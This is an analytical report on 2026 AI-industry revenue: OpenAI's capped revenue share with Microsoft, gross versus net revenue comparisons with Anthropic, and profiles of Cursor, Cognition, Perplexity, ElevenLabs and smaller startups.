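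In a joint statement OpenAI published that month, the two companies said Azure was still the only cloud for OpenAI's "stateless" APIs, the ordinary kind that keeps no record between requests. The April terms removed that restriction, so Amazon and Google can now sell everything OpenAI makes.

### Whether the 20% rate still applies

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue at the same percentage, according to the companies' own text, so MediaPost was wrong to describe the 20% share as having ended. *The Decoder* and DigitalToday correctly reported the rate and the 2030 end date, although *The Decoder* left out the cap.

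Neither company stated the percentage in these announcements. The 20% figure comes from press reports, but they agree with one another. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news report from the day of the April announcement, also describes the continuing payments as 20%. Microsoft confirmed in its July accounts that it will keep receiving the payments.

The cap's existence is official, but its size is less certain. On 11 May The Information reported a limit of $38 billion, citing one unnamed person with knowledge of the arrangement, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the figure, and neither OpenAI nor Microsoft immediately responded to its questions.

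### Two payments in opposite directions

Until April 2026, Microsoft also paid OpenAI part of the proceeds from selling access to OpenAI's models on Azure. Both payments were called "revenue share", but they affect OpenAI's revenue differently.

Suppose a law firm spends $100 on OpenAI's models. If it buys from OpenAI, OpenAI is the seller, so it books $100 of revenue and counts the $20 it owes Microsoft as a cost. If the firm buys the same service on Azure, Microsoft is the seller and books the $100. Under the old terms, Microsoft might have passed on, say, $20 to OpenAI, which would have booked only that $20 as revenue.

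Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's products and in return no longer pays OpenAI a share of the revenue from reselling them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). PPC Land's *Microsoft and OpenAI rewrite the deal* also distinguishes these payments, which stopped, from OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, which continue.

OpenAI gets no share of new sales on Azure, so it has nothing to record for them. Its practice of booking Microsoft's sales net, which Axios still described in September, therefore matters only for the months before the change.

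Sales through Amazon and Google are more complicated, because two companies can take a cut. In their February statement, OpenAI and Microsoft said the revenue share "has always included" revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers. They announced no exemption in April. If Amazon keeps $25 of a $100 sale, and OpenAI books the remaining $75 and owes Microsoft a fifth of that, the three routes compare like this:

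| The law firm spends $100 through | OpenAI's revenue | Owed to Microsoft | Left for OpenAI before other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI directly | $100 | $20 | $80 |
| Amazon | $75 | $15 | $60 |
| Microsoft | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Amazon's $25 is an assumption. If Microsoft's share is based on the full price instead, OpenAI keeps $55 of the Amazon sale. The order of the three routes doesn't depend on either number. OpenAI now has a strong reason to steer customers away from Azure, although it presumably doesn't pay for the computing behind Microsoft's sales.

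The last row also affects the May count. The Information leaves out listed companies, so if Microsoft sells $100 of OpenAI's models, the total does not change, but if Amazon sells $100 of Claude, Anthropic's revenue rises by $100. The figures for OpenAI therefore understate how much customers spend on its models. The missing amount is probably smaller than OpenAI's direct sales of model access, because businesses bought more access from OpenAI than from Microsoft over the three years of exclusivity, according to data reported by The Information.

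### The payments in Microsoft's accounts

Microsoft has to disclose its dealings with OpenAI because it owns about a quarter of the company. In the year to June 2026, it booked $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, including both revenue-share payments and OpenAI's purchases, mainly of computing.

Microsoft doesn't separate the two, but OpenAI's revenue allows an estimate. OpenAI booked $12.4 billion in the first half of 2026, and its run rates for the second half of 2025 imply between $7 billion and $8 billion. The revenue share, a fifth of the roughly $20 billion total, was therefore about $4 billion, or about a sixth of what Microsoft earned from OpenAI that year.

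OpenAI's payments to Microsoft have risen quickly since. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports, based on Microsoft's quarterly filing, that Microsoft recorded $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026. That was about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue and more than it made from Xbox. OpenAI's revenue from all its customers that quarter was also about $10 billion. About $2 billion of Microsoft's $10 billion came from the revenue share.

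At the end of June, OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6 billion, a quarter of the year's charges. Some of the debt may be revenue share that the October 2025 agreement let OpenAI pay later, but it could equally be ordinary cloud bills.

### What the cap is worth

At the $30 billion of annualized revenue that OpenAI had in May, a 20% share costs $6 billion a year. Reaching the $38 billion cap at that pace would take six years and four months, but the payments stop after four years and eight months, at the end of 2030. OpenAI would have paid $28 billion by then, so the cap would never take effect.

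At twice the revenue, the annual payment is $12 billion and OpenAI reaches the cap in three years and two months, around the end of June 2029. The cap then saves OpenAI the $18 billion it would otherwise owe over the remaining eighteen months. In the last row below, revenue starts at $30 billion and doubles every May.

| OpenAI's annualized revenue | Cap reached | Owed by end of 2030 without a cap | Saved |
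|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion throughout | never | $28 billion | nothing |
| $60 billion throughout | mid-2029 | $56 billion | $18 billion |
| $30 billion, doubling every year | early 2029 | $154 billion | $116 billion |

These calculations count only payments on revenue earned after April 2026. OpenAI's total revenue up to then was probably below $30 billion, so it owed Microsoft at most $6 billion on it. If the $38 billion cap also covers those earlier payments, OpenAI would reach it six months sooner in the second row, and the saving would rise to $24 billion. In the first row, the total would still fall short of the cap.

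The $38 billion cap is a fifth of $190 billion, so OpenAI gains from it only if its revenue from May 2026 to the end of 2030 exceeds $190 billion, an average of about $41 billion a year. Its run rate of $50 billion in November was already above that average. By the end of that month, OpenAI had probably used between $4 billion and $5 billion of the cap. If revenue stayed flat from then on, OpenAI would reach the cap around April 2030 and save about $7.5 billion.

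The Information's estimate of the saving is much larger, at $97 billion through 2030, according to Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*. OpenAI still pays $38 billion, so without a cap it would pay $135 billion, which is a fifth of $675 billion in revenue. The estimate therefore assumes revenue somewhat below the last row of the table and far above anything OpenAI has reached. It is best read as what the cap would save if OpenAI's growth plans work out. OpenAI's fourth-quarter revenue was running nearly 20% below its internal outlook, so the likely saving has shrunk.

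If those plans worked out, OpenAI would pay Microsoft 5.6% of its revenue over the whole period, less than the 8% it had projected for the end of the decade. It would still get the reduction it wanted, but by paying the full 20% for a few years and then nothing.

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI helps explain why it agreed. As a shareholder, it owns about 25% of whatever OpenAI keeps, so it gives up roughly 75 cents for every dollar of payments it forgoes. It also stopped paying OpenAI for sales on Azure. Reuters noted that the cap could make OpenAI more attractive to investors before its planned listing. That would raise the value of Microsoft's stake. The Information estimates that services related to OpenAI's technology had already brought Microsoft more than $30 billion in revenue under the original deal, over twice what it had invested.

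### In what sense the payments inflate revenue

The OpenAI revenue figure that Efrati and Palazzolo called somewhat inflated reflects real sales. It is inflated only as a measure of what OpenAI has available to spend, because it includes Microsoft's share. That share is $6 billion of OpenAI's $30 billion in annualized revenue, which leaves $24 billion to cover servers, salaries and other costs. The 20% that goes to Microsoft is close to the proportion Anthropic paid in partner fees, which was about 17% of its total revenue in the first half of 2026.

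A company's revenue isn't inflated just because some of it goes to suppliers. But the revenue share differs from most bills because OpenAI can't reduce it by running its business better. Microsoft receives a fifth of each sale, regardless of how much profit the sale makes. Office rent, by contrast, stays the same when sales double. Computing costs do rise with use, but faster chips or smaller models reduce them.

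The revenue share can turn a profitable customer into an unprofitable one. Suppose a subscriber who pays $20 a month uses $17 of computing. OpenAI would make $3 without the revenue share, but it owes Microsoft $4, so it loses $1. Anthropic may owe its partners less on such sales if their fees depend on the cost of delivery, as its filing suggests.

Once OpenAI reaches the cap, or at the latest when 2030 ends, the same subscriber becomes profitable again. OpenAI will then keep 20 cents more of every dollar, though its revenue will not change on that day. An investor comparing its 2028 and 2031 revenue would need to treat the later dollars as worth more.

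## The share and the ranking on a common basis

Anthropic paid its cloud partners about 17% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI owes Microsoft 20% of its revenue. Because the two rates are close, subtracting both payments barely changes the 89% share and leaves Anthropic in first place. Subtracting only Anthropic's payments, as OpenAI does when it compares the two companies, makes them nearly equal in the May count but still leaves Anthropic well ahead in the revenue both companies booked that quarter.

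### The share without partner payments

Taking 20% off the two leaders' $71.2 billion leaves them with $57.0 billion. If the other 32 companies keep their full $8.8 billion, the total is $65.8 billion and the leaders' share is 86.6%. Taking 17% off Anthropic's revenue and 20% off OpenAI's gives a share of 86.9%.

Both results assume that the smaller companies pay no partners, which probably understates the leaders' share. If the other 32 also gave up 20%, the share would return to 89%, because cutting everyone's revenue by the same proportion leaves shares unchanged. The leaders' share should therefore be between 87% and 89%.

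The same 20% deduction lowers the share six months earlier from 84.5% to 81.3%, or to about 82% after allowing for the lower fees Anthropic paid in 2025. Either way, the leaders' share still rose by about five points over the six months. Partners would have to take just over half of the leaders' revenue to bring the May share down to 80%, and neither company's known terms come close to that.

### How large a deduction would reverse the ranking

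The ranking is more sensitive than the share because the two companies were closer in revenue to each other than to any other company. The first row of the table below uses the May count, with Anthropic at $40 billion (half the total) and OpenAI at $31.2 billion (the rest of the 89%). The last two columns show the proportion of revenue Anthropic would have to pay partners before OpenAI moved ahead.

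| Figures compared | Anthropic | OpenAI | Only Anthropic's payments removed | OpenAI's 20% removed too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May count | $40 billion | $31.2 billion | 22% | 38% |
| Second-quarter revenue | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | 42% | 54% |
| Third-quarter revenue | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion | 41% | 53% |

Anthropic still leads in every row after a 17% deduction. In the May count, the deduction lowers its figure from $40 billion to $33.2 billion, which is $2 billion more than OpenAI's figure before paying Microsoft and $8 billion more than OpenAI's figure afterward.

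But the 17% is an average over six months in which the fees were probably rising. If Anthropic paid partners about 8% of its first-quarter revenue, as it did in 2025, its second-quarter rate was 20% or 21%. That would leave it with about $32 billion in the May count, less than $1 billion ahead of OpenAI's figure with nothing deducted. In the most extreme case, where all the fees fell in the second quarter, the rate would be 24% and OpenAI would be ahead. So the May count doesn't establish which company is ahead if only Anthropic's payments are deducted.

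The second-quarter accounts allow a comparison of the two companies on a common basis. In the May count, Anthropic's figure was probably about two weeks old, and OpenAI's was higher than its booked revenue supports. On booked revenue, Anthropic would fall behind OpenAI only if it paid partners at least 42% of its sales, nearly twice the most it can have paid.

In April the gap was much narrower. A 17% deduction would have cut Anthropic's newly announced $30 billion to $24.9 billion, compared with OpenAI's $24 billion. Albergotti had good reason that month to doubt that Anthropic was already ahead, although the filing now suggests the two were about level.

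### OpenAI's $70 billion and $50 billion

OpenAI's figures were disputed in the fall. On 29 September Mills reported for Axios that the company's run rate had grown more than 70% since the start of the third quarter, to almost $70 billion, and that sales to businesses had more than doubled. Her article compared this run rate with Anthropic's $65 billion for July but didn't mention that the two companies count partner sales differently.

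Nine days later, on 8 October, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors its annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion. A person familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that this was the September figure, in a story carried by KSL, *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. OpenAI had given the higher figure for the same month at a separate investor event, so two groups of investors received annualized figures $20 billion apart within days of each other.

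*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) cites unnamed people who agree that OpenAI tried to "gross up" its revenue because investors wanted a figure they could compare directly with Anthropic's. The higher number included partners' gross revenue, and the lower one was net. Mills adds that both companies comply with US accounting rules.

Stocks had opened lower that day and fell faster after the report. The Nasdaq lost 1.25%, its worst day since mid-August, and the S&P 500 lost 0.5%, Wheatley reported. Companies that sell computing or chips to the AI industry fell further:

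- CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 8%.
- Oracle, which has multibillion-dollar contracts with OpenAI, fell 5.5%.
- Intel fell 5.3%, and the server maker Super Micro almost 5%.
- AMD and Broadcom each fell 4%, and Nvidia 2.9%.

OpenAI hadn't lost any customers between the two reports. But when Oracle's shares fell, investors who had taken the $70 billion literally had reason to sell. OpenAI can pay its suppliers only from money it receives, which excludes a partner's part of a sale.

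### Fitting the figures together

Wheatley writes that media outlets had widely reported $68 billion two months before, which would be August, but that date is almost certainly wrong. Mills and Reuters both place the higher figure in September. In August, $68 billion would have put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic's $65 billion, but coverage that month described OpenAI as falling behind. The figures reported then were also much lower. Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that annualized revenue was about to pass $40 billion, and You and Bye put it above that level by the end of the month.

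That $40 billion and October's $50 billion belong to the same series, as OpenAI's growth rates show. The company told investors that its run rate grew 77% in the third quarter, Wheatley reports. Working back from $50 billion at the end of September:

1. The run rate at the start of July was about $28 billion (50 ÷ 1.77). Second-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, gives $26.8 billion.
2. By mid-August it had grown 35%, according to Sacra, which makes about $38 billion. That is slightly below the level Bloomberg expected OpenAI to pass.
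3. Another 31% over the remaining six weeks takes it to $50 billion, so growth was fairly even across the quarter.

The same arithmetic on the grossed-up figure gives $38 billion to $40 billion in July and $68 billion to $70 billion at the end of the quarter. The higher figure was therefore about 1.4 times the lower one at both points, and the growth rate was the same on either method. The level of OpenAI's revenue changed in October, but this did not affect its claim to be growing fast in the summer.

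Only the lower series fits the roughly $10 billion that OpenAI booked for the quarter. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) cites The Wall Street Journal for growth of roughly 50% between the second and third quarters. The 77% is also compatible with that figure, because it compares the last days of June with the last days of September, while the 50% compares the average of each quarter.

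### What the extra $20 billion could be

Neither company has published the calculation behind the $70 billion, and the size of the adjustment is odd. Anthropic makes nearly half its sales through cloud companies, yet booking those sales gross raises its revenue only about 20% above the net figure. OpenAI's adjustment raised its revenue by 40%, although about half its business is with consumers, most of whom presumably buy ChatGPT directly.

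Partners' cuts alone can't account for it. If partners keep 35 cents of each dollar, as Anthropic's did in the first half of 2026, they would have to sell $57 billion of OpenAI's products a year for their cuts to total $20 billion. But consumers supply almost $25 billion of the $70 billion, which leaves about $45 billion for all other sales.

So the adjustment must include sales from which OpenAI books little or nothing. The sources differ on which sales those are. Mills writes that OpenAI records only its share of certain partner sales, while Reuters says OpenAI leaves out sales through partners such as Amazon and Google. But those two clouds have been allowed to sell OpenAI's full range only since the end of April. To reach $20 billion a year by September, they would have had to overtake within five months the pace at which all of Anthropic's partners combined sold Claude in the first half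 of the year.

Microsoft's sales on Azure are the more likely source of most of it, since Microsoft has sold OpenAI's models for years and now keeps all the proceeds from new sales. If OpenAI included those sales, the $70 billion would be a fair estimate of what customers spend on OpenAI's models, but it would overstate OpenAI's revenue under either company's accounting. Anthropic books the full price only where it regards itself as the seller, and Microsoft is the seller on Azure.

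The same adjustment in May would have raised OpenAI's revenue from $31.2 billion to about $44 billion, and Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share to 90.5%. These are upper limits, because the May figure may already have included some partner sales.

### The argument over method

OpenAI complained about Anthropic's method well before producing a figure on the same basis. Reuters reported in June that OpenAI had told investors and employees that the method inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars, according to 龙. Axios reported that OpenAI regards net revenue as the more accurate measure. The argument has some force, because Anthropic never gets to spend a cloud company's cut, and if the two companies made identical sales through identical partners, Anthropic would report more revenue.

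Anthropic responds that it follows established accounting rules, which require a company that is the principal in a sale to report the gross amount. That is a good defense of its accounts, but it doesn't make its revenue comparable with OpenAI's, and comparing their headline numbers can be misleading.

OpenAI is therefore right that readers should adjust the figures, but it overstated how much difference the adjustment makes. Denise Dresser's April memo took $8 billion off Anthropic's $30 billion, a cut of 27%. The same cut would reduce Anthropic's second-quarter revenue from $11.6 billion to $8.5 billion, still about a quarter more than OpenAI's $6.7 billion. Anthropic's side understated the difference. The person who told Axios that net booking would reduce Anthropic's revenue by only 6% to 10% put its August lead at $19 billion to $21 billion. Using the 17% in the filing, the lead was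 about $14 billion.

The comparison is also incomplete if it subtracts the cloud companies' cuts from Anthropic's revenue but not what OpenAI owes Microsoft from OpenAI's. There is an accounting reason to treat the two differently, since OpenAI pays Microsoft on sales that Microsoft had no part in, which looks more like a royalty than a sales commission. But an investor who wants to know how much each company has left for servers and salaries has to subtract both.

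These are the possible comparisons for the end of September, assuming that Anthropic's partner fees were still 17% of its revenue:

| Basis | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company's own method | $71 billion | $50 billion | $21 billion |
| Partner sales at full price for both | $71 billion | $70 billion | $1 billion |
| After cloud companies' cuts | $59 billion | $50 billion | $9 billion |
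| After OpenAI's payments to Microsoft as well | $59 billion | $40 billion | $19 billion |

Anthropic leads in every row, but its lead in the second row is smaller than the rounding in the figures. That row depends on OpenAI's unexplained adjustment and reflects a single point at the end of OpenAI's best quarter of the year. Raising OpenAI's booked revenue for the whole third quarter by the same 40% gives $14 billion, compared with Anthropic's $17 billion.

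The third row is the best comparison of the two companies' revenue, because it counts their sales through cloud companies the same way and doesn't depend on a guess about Azure. It cuts Anthropic's reported lead by more than half. The fee rate behind it could have changed since June, but Anthropic would have had to pay partners 30% of its revenue to lose the lead.

OpenAI's run rate has stayed at about $50 billion since September, so the choice of method matters less to the ranking. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion by the end of October, or about $67 billion after a 17% deduction. If OpenAI's grossed-up figure also stayed flat, it was about $70 billion, close to Anthropic's net figure and $11 billion below its gross figure.

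Outsiders still can't reproduce OpenAI's number. Landymore describes it as income from active subscriptions plus a projection of customers' use over a year, which is looser than multiplying four weeks of revenue by 13. OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates the figure, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

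## The other 32 companies

The 32 startups other than Anthropic and OpenAI had a combined annualized revenue of about $8.8 billion in May 2026. Cursor, a coding company, probably had more than a third of that, and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, owned it three months later. Two of the other large startups have grown fast on their own. Cognition has nearly tripled its revenue since May, and Perplexity has roughly doubled its own.

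### Who is on the list

The full list of companies is behind The Information's paywall. Coverage of the May article names Cursor, Cognition, Perplexity and ElevenLabs among the 32. DigitalToday named Midjourney, Lovable, Suno and xAI in the top ten of the edition from the turn of the year. The first three were presumably still in the count in May, since startups of that size are hard to leave out. xAI is less certain, because SpaceX bought it in February. DigitalToday also discusses OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot, in its account of that earlier edition. That leaves at least 23 of the 32 companies unnamed.

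The smaller companies' total revenue depends mainly on Cursor's, which was growing so quickly that reports from the same month give different figures. SentiSense's *SpaceX Acquires AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion in All-Stock Deal* puts Cursor's revenue at about $2 billion in February 2026 and about $4 billion in mid-June. ABI Research, a technology research firm, also gives $4 billion for June, but Barchart gives $2.6 billion. If Cursor's revenue doubled at a steady rate between February and June, it passed $2.6 billion around the start of April, so Barchart's figure may be two months old. On the same assumption, Cursor's revenue was about $3.4 billion when Efrati and Palazzolo published their analysis.

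The Information's figure for Cursor isn't public, and estimates of how the rest of the group did depend heavily on it. Cognition, Perplexity and ElevenLabs each had about $500 million in revenue as of May. At the turn of the year, those three and Cursor together had roughly $2.2 billion, which left $3.6 billion for the other 28 companies.

| Cursor's revenue in the May count | Cursor's share of the $8.8 billion | Left for the other 28 | Growth of the other 28 since the turn of the year |
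|---|---|---|---|
| $2.0 billion (February figure) | 23% | $5.3 billion | 47% |
| $2.6 billion (Barchart) | 30% | $4.7 billion | 31% |
| $3.4 billion (steady growth) | 39% | $3.9 billion | 8% |
| $4.0 billion (June figure) | 45% | $3.3 billion | –8% |

The third row uses the best estimate of Cursor's actual revenue that month. In that case, Cursor accounted for $2.2 billion of the $3 billion that the 32 companies added, and the 28 smaller companies hardly grew. If The Information used the February figure instead, the 28 grew almost as fast as the whole group. The 50% growth of the 32 companies could therefore reflect a broad rise or mostly Cursor's growth. Across the four cases, average revenue for the 28 ranged from $118 million to $189 million.

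### Cursor

Cursor is a code editor, a program for writing and changing code, with AI models built in. It is made by Anysphere, a company founded in 2022. Early versions suggested the next few lines as the developer typed, while newer ones take on whole tasks. Developers or their employers pay a subscription that covers a certain amount of model use, and heavy users pay more.

Few companies have grown as quickly as Cursor. Buchanan lists how long AI startups took to reach $100 million in annual recurring revenue and includes Cursor twice, at about 12 months and at about 20. Either one figure is wrong or the two start from different dates, but both are very fast. Cursor passed $1 billion around the end of 2025, and Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* puts it at $1.2 billion at that point. ABI Research reports that investors put in $2.3 billion in November 2025 at a valuation of $29.3 billion.

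According to Sacra, Cursor was also in trouble. Many of Cursor's customers used Anthropic's models, and Anthropic's own Claude Code passed Cursor in revenue in late 2025. Cursor's managers declared a state of emergency and made training their own model the priority, though training a strong model takes far more computing power than a startup of Cursor's size usually has. Cursor's revenue still more than tripled over the next six months, so the emergency was more about depending on a supplier that had become a competitor than about sales.

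### Cursor's sale to SpaceX

SpaceX had the computing power but lacked a popular product for programmers. In February 2026, it had bought xAI, Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, at a $250 billion valuation, according to PitchBook (2026).

In April, SpaceX and Cursor announced an unusual agreement. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) reported that SpaceX could either buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for their work together. The $10 billion alone was several times Cursor's annual sales at the time. Cursor also got to train its Composer 2.5 model on SpaceX's supercomputer, Colossus. ABI Research says SpaceX had 30 days after its stock market listing to exercise its option to buy Cursor.

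SpaceX listed on 12 June and agreed four days later to buy Cursor for $60 billion, entirely in its own shares, as Nusca reported in *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). SentiSense put SpaceX's market value above $2.7 trillion after the news, so the price was a little over 2% of the company. The deal closed on 14 August, and Cursor keeps its name. The day before the deal closed, Cursor had announced that it was acquiring the startup Firetiger, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*.

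PitchBook's analysts wrote in the spring that xAI kept absorbing enormous amounts of capital with "no clear path to competitive parity" with the leading labs, and they saw the Cursor deal as another example of this. The price looks less extravagant than their criticism suggests. The $60 billion the companies agreed on in April was about 23 times Cursor's revenue at the time, and only 15 times its revenue by June. Investors in Cognition were paying 53 times revenue that spring.

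Cursor promised customers more capable models at lower cost, and cited Grok 4.6, which came out in the week the deal closed, as an early result. But the sale also led OpenAI to notify SpaceX on 28 August that it would end its contract to provide models to Cursor, with a proposed shutoff date of 12 November. Cursor would get no new OpenAI models in the meantime, including the forthcoming Astra.

OpenAI explained its reasons in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026). Its contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of owner, and it said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. It pointed out that Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the decision, since it sells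 a coding agent that competes with Cursor and models that compete with Grok. But it was also giving up a large customer, and it gave the longest notice the contract provided for.

Cursor's revenue since the sale is hard to determine because SpaceX reports it within an AI segment that also includes Grok, the social network X, and computing capacity leased to Anthropic and Google. The segment's revenue rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter to $7.56 billion in the third (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). At June's pace of $4 billion a year, Cursor would have contributed about $0.5 billion in the 48 days after the deal closed. That is a tenth of the segment's increase, so the increase is weak evidence of how Cursor is doing.

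The sale also affects The Information's series, which excludes listed companies. SpaceX is listed, so Cursor drops out along with it. Removing $3.4 billion for Cursor from the May figures raises Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share from 89% to 93%, though no customer has changed supplier. If Anthropic drops out too, OpenAI has 85% of the remaining revenue.

### Cognition

Cognition started in January 2024 and sells Devin, an agent that works through programming jobs largely on its own. A company might have Devin pick up each bug report as it arrives, look for the cause and propose a fix for an engineer to approve. Cognition meters this work in Agent Compute Units, and its revenue rises as customers give Devin more to do.

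Cognition's annualized revenue was $73 million in June 2025. The next month it bought Windsurf, a code editor similar to Cursor, so Devin didn't produce all of the later growth. By early 2026 revenue was around $400 million. Hwang counts Cognition among the companies above $500 million in May, but the company's own figure for its funding round late that month was $492 million. Revenue had reached almost $900 million by 8 September, according to Cognition's *Do it all with Devin* (2026). On 25 September, Cognition (2026) announced that it had crossed $1 billion.

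The latest figure is from 3 December, when Cognition (2026) reported over $1.4 billion along with new funding of more than $3 billion. Its valuation has risen almost exactly in step with its revenue:

| Funding round | Annualized revenue | Valuation | Valuation as a multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | $492 million | $26 billion | 53 |
| September 2026 | almost $900 million | $48 billion | 53 |
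| December 2026 | over $1.4 billion | $78 billion | 56 |

*Cognition hit $48bn without paying a higher multiple* (Dina, 2026) made this comparison for the first two rounds. Cognition's valuation rose because its revenue grew, not because investors became more optimistic about each dollar of it. They paid the same high price per dollar, which makes sense only if the growth continues for years.

Strong demand for the shares has kept the price there. Shortly before the September round closed, 赵's *AI编程独角兽Cognition新轮融资近10亿美元，估值飙升至470亿美元* cited a Bloomberg report that investors had offered nearly $10 billion for a round of about $1 billion. Cognition took more than $2 billion. In August, the same Chinese site had reported that SpaceX, after Cursor, also tried to buy Cognition, which refused.

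Cognition's December announcement suggests that customers may be paying less for each code change Devin makes. Since September, the number of changes that customers accept each day had risen 95%, while revenue had risen about 56%, so revenue per accepted change had fallen by about a fifth. Cognition also says it made Devin's sessions up to 40% more cost-efficient over the same period, which could explain the drop. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, since Devin also does work that ends in no code change. About 20% of its sessions now involve security, such as looking for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

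Most of the customers Cognition names are large organizations, including Nvidia, Goldman Sachs, Mercedes-Benz and the US Navy. Citi has given Devin to 14,000 engineers. Cognition tells such customers that it is independent and can combine other companies' models as well as its own. That argument became easier to make after August, when OpenAI decided to stop supplying Cursor because of who owned it.

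### Perplexity

Perplexity runs a search service that reads web pages and writes an answer with links to its sources. It first offered free use and flat monthly subscriptions. More recently it added agents for longer jobs, such as researching a market and preparing a report, and charges for those by use.

Hwang cites a Financial Times report that Perplexity's annual recurring revenue passed $450 million in March 2026, 50% more than a month earlier, which implies about $300 million in February. The report attributed the growth to the new agents and usage-based billing. This billing can raise revenue without adding customers. For example, if a subscriber who pays $20 a month also runs $30 worth of agent jobs, Perplexity's revenue from that person rises to $50 for the month.

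Perplexity's annualized revenue did not fall back after March, though some subscribers may only have been trying out a new product then. It was above $500 million by the time of The Information's count. Eastmoney's *Perplexity首席执行官表示 年化收入刚刚突破10亿美元* (2026), a one-line item, reported that chief executive Aravind Srinivas said on 17 November that it had just passed $1 billion.

Growth since March has averaged about 10% a month, far below March's 50% but enough to triple revenue in a year. The figure comes from an executive of a company considering a share sale, so it deserves some caution until accounts are available.

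Those accounts could come sooner than Perplexity had planned. In June the company still aimed to list its shares in 2028 and said the filings by OpenAI and Anthropic had not changed its timetable (Dina, 2026, *Perplexity keeps 2028 IPO plan as OpenAI and Anthropic file*). By November Srinivas thought 2027 was possible, according to a German business site (Dobler, 2026, *Srinivas*).

*Who Owns Perplexity?* (2026), a profile on the public relations news site Everything-PR, puts Perplexity's last confirmed valuation at $20 billion and lists Nvidia and the venture firms IVP, NEA and Accel among its owners. That valuation is 20 times November's revenue, little more than a third of Cognition's multiple, though the comparison is unfair to Perplexity because Cognition's valuation is from December and Perplexity's is from before much of its growth.

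### ElevenLabs

ElevenLabs turns text into speech that sounds human. Publishers can use it to produce audiobooks, and companies to build phone agents that talk with callers. Customers buy a monthly allowance of generated speech, and large businesses negotiate their own contracts. In 2025 the company also moved into music and entertainment, where it works with the actors Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey on AI versions of their voices.

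ElevenLabs' revenue grew from $330 million (DigitalToday's figure) or about $350 million (Hwang's) at the end of 2025 to more than $500 million in early May. That is roughly 45% to 50% growth in four months, about the same as for the 32 companies as a group. No newer revenue figure has come out, but the company's valuation has doubled. It raised $500 million at an $11 billion valuation in February, in a round that Sequoia Capital led, and a November ranking of AI companies lists it at $22 billion.

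Unlike Cursor, ElevenLabs trains the models at the center of its product. The market research site AIMultiple notes that ElevenLabs, by specializing in voice, has reached about the same revenue as companies that build general-purpose models. ElevenLabs still needs a language model to work out what its agents should say to callers, but it doesn't need to buy from Anthropic or OpenAI to generate the voice.

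### The smaller app startups

Suno makes songs from written descriptions. Its users are mostly individuals who pay by subscription, and few consumer AI apps have many paying users. In *Music App Suno Nearly Quadruples Annual Recurring Revenue to $150 Million*, Palazzolo reported that Suno's revenue had grown nearly fourfold in a year, and named ChatGPT as the only true breakout consumer app that came to mind so far. Suno had passed $200 million by early 2026, according to DigitalToday.

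Midjourney sells subscriptions to an image generator, and Lovable, a Swedish company, lets people without programming skills build a website or an app by describing it. Buchanan reports that Midjourney took about 17 months to reach $100 million and Lovable 8. There is little other evidence of their revenue. *The AI Leaderboard*, an unsigned website, listed Midjourney at $500 million and Lovable at $200 million by February 2026. The Midjourney figure would put the company level with Perplexity and ElevenLabs, yet neither Hwang nor MediaPost mentions it among the companies above $500 million. Either its revenue was just below $500 million or the website's figure was too high.

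The site also lists Midjourney as having 107 employees, which would be $4.7 million of revenue per employee. If both numbers are even roughly right, a very small company can earn a lot from one popular model.

OpenEvidence, by contrast, makes its money from drug companies and other advertisers, which pay to appear beside its chatbot's answers to doctors' questions. The chatbot draws those answers from medical journals. DigitalToday put the company's annualized revenue at $150 million at the end of 2025. In October 2025 OpenEvidence was supporting about 15 million clinical consultations a month, up from 8.5 million in July, so it earned roughly 80 cents on each.

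According to The Information, OpenEvidence was selling only a tenth of its advertising space, and DigitalToday concludes that it could earn more than $1 billion by selling the rest. Selling all the space at the same price per slot would bring in $1.5 billion. The actual total would probably be lower, because advertisers buy the best slots first and ten times as many advertisements could put off the doctors who use the service. Investors valued the company at $6 billion in a late-2025 round, or 40 times its revenue.

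OpenEvidence may not have been in the May count, which covered sales of AI apps and of access to models. Advertising around an AI app is, strictly speaking, neither, but leaving out ad revenue would be odd given that OpenAI has been testing ads in ChatGPT.

### Other model companies

The count also covers companies that train general-purpose models, including xAI in the previous edition. In that edition, the eight companies in the top ten after the two leaders had about $3.6 billion in revenue. The figures above for the seven others add up to about $3.1 billion, so The Information was counting roughly $450 million for xAI. Any error in the Midjourney or Lovable figure would change that estimate by the same amount.

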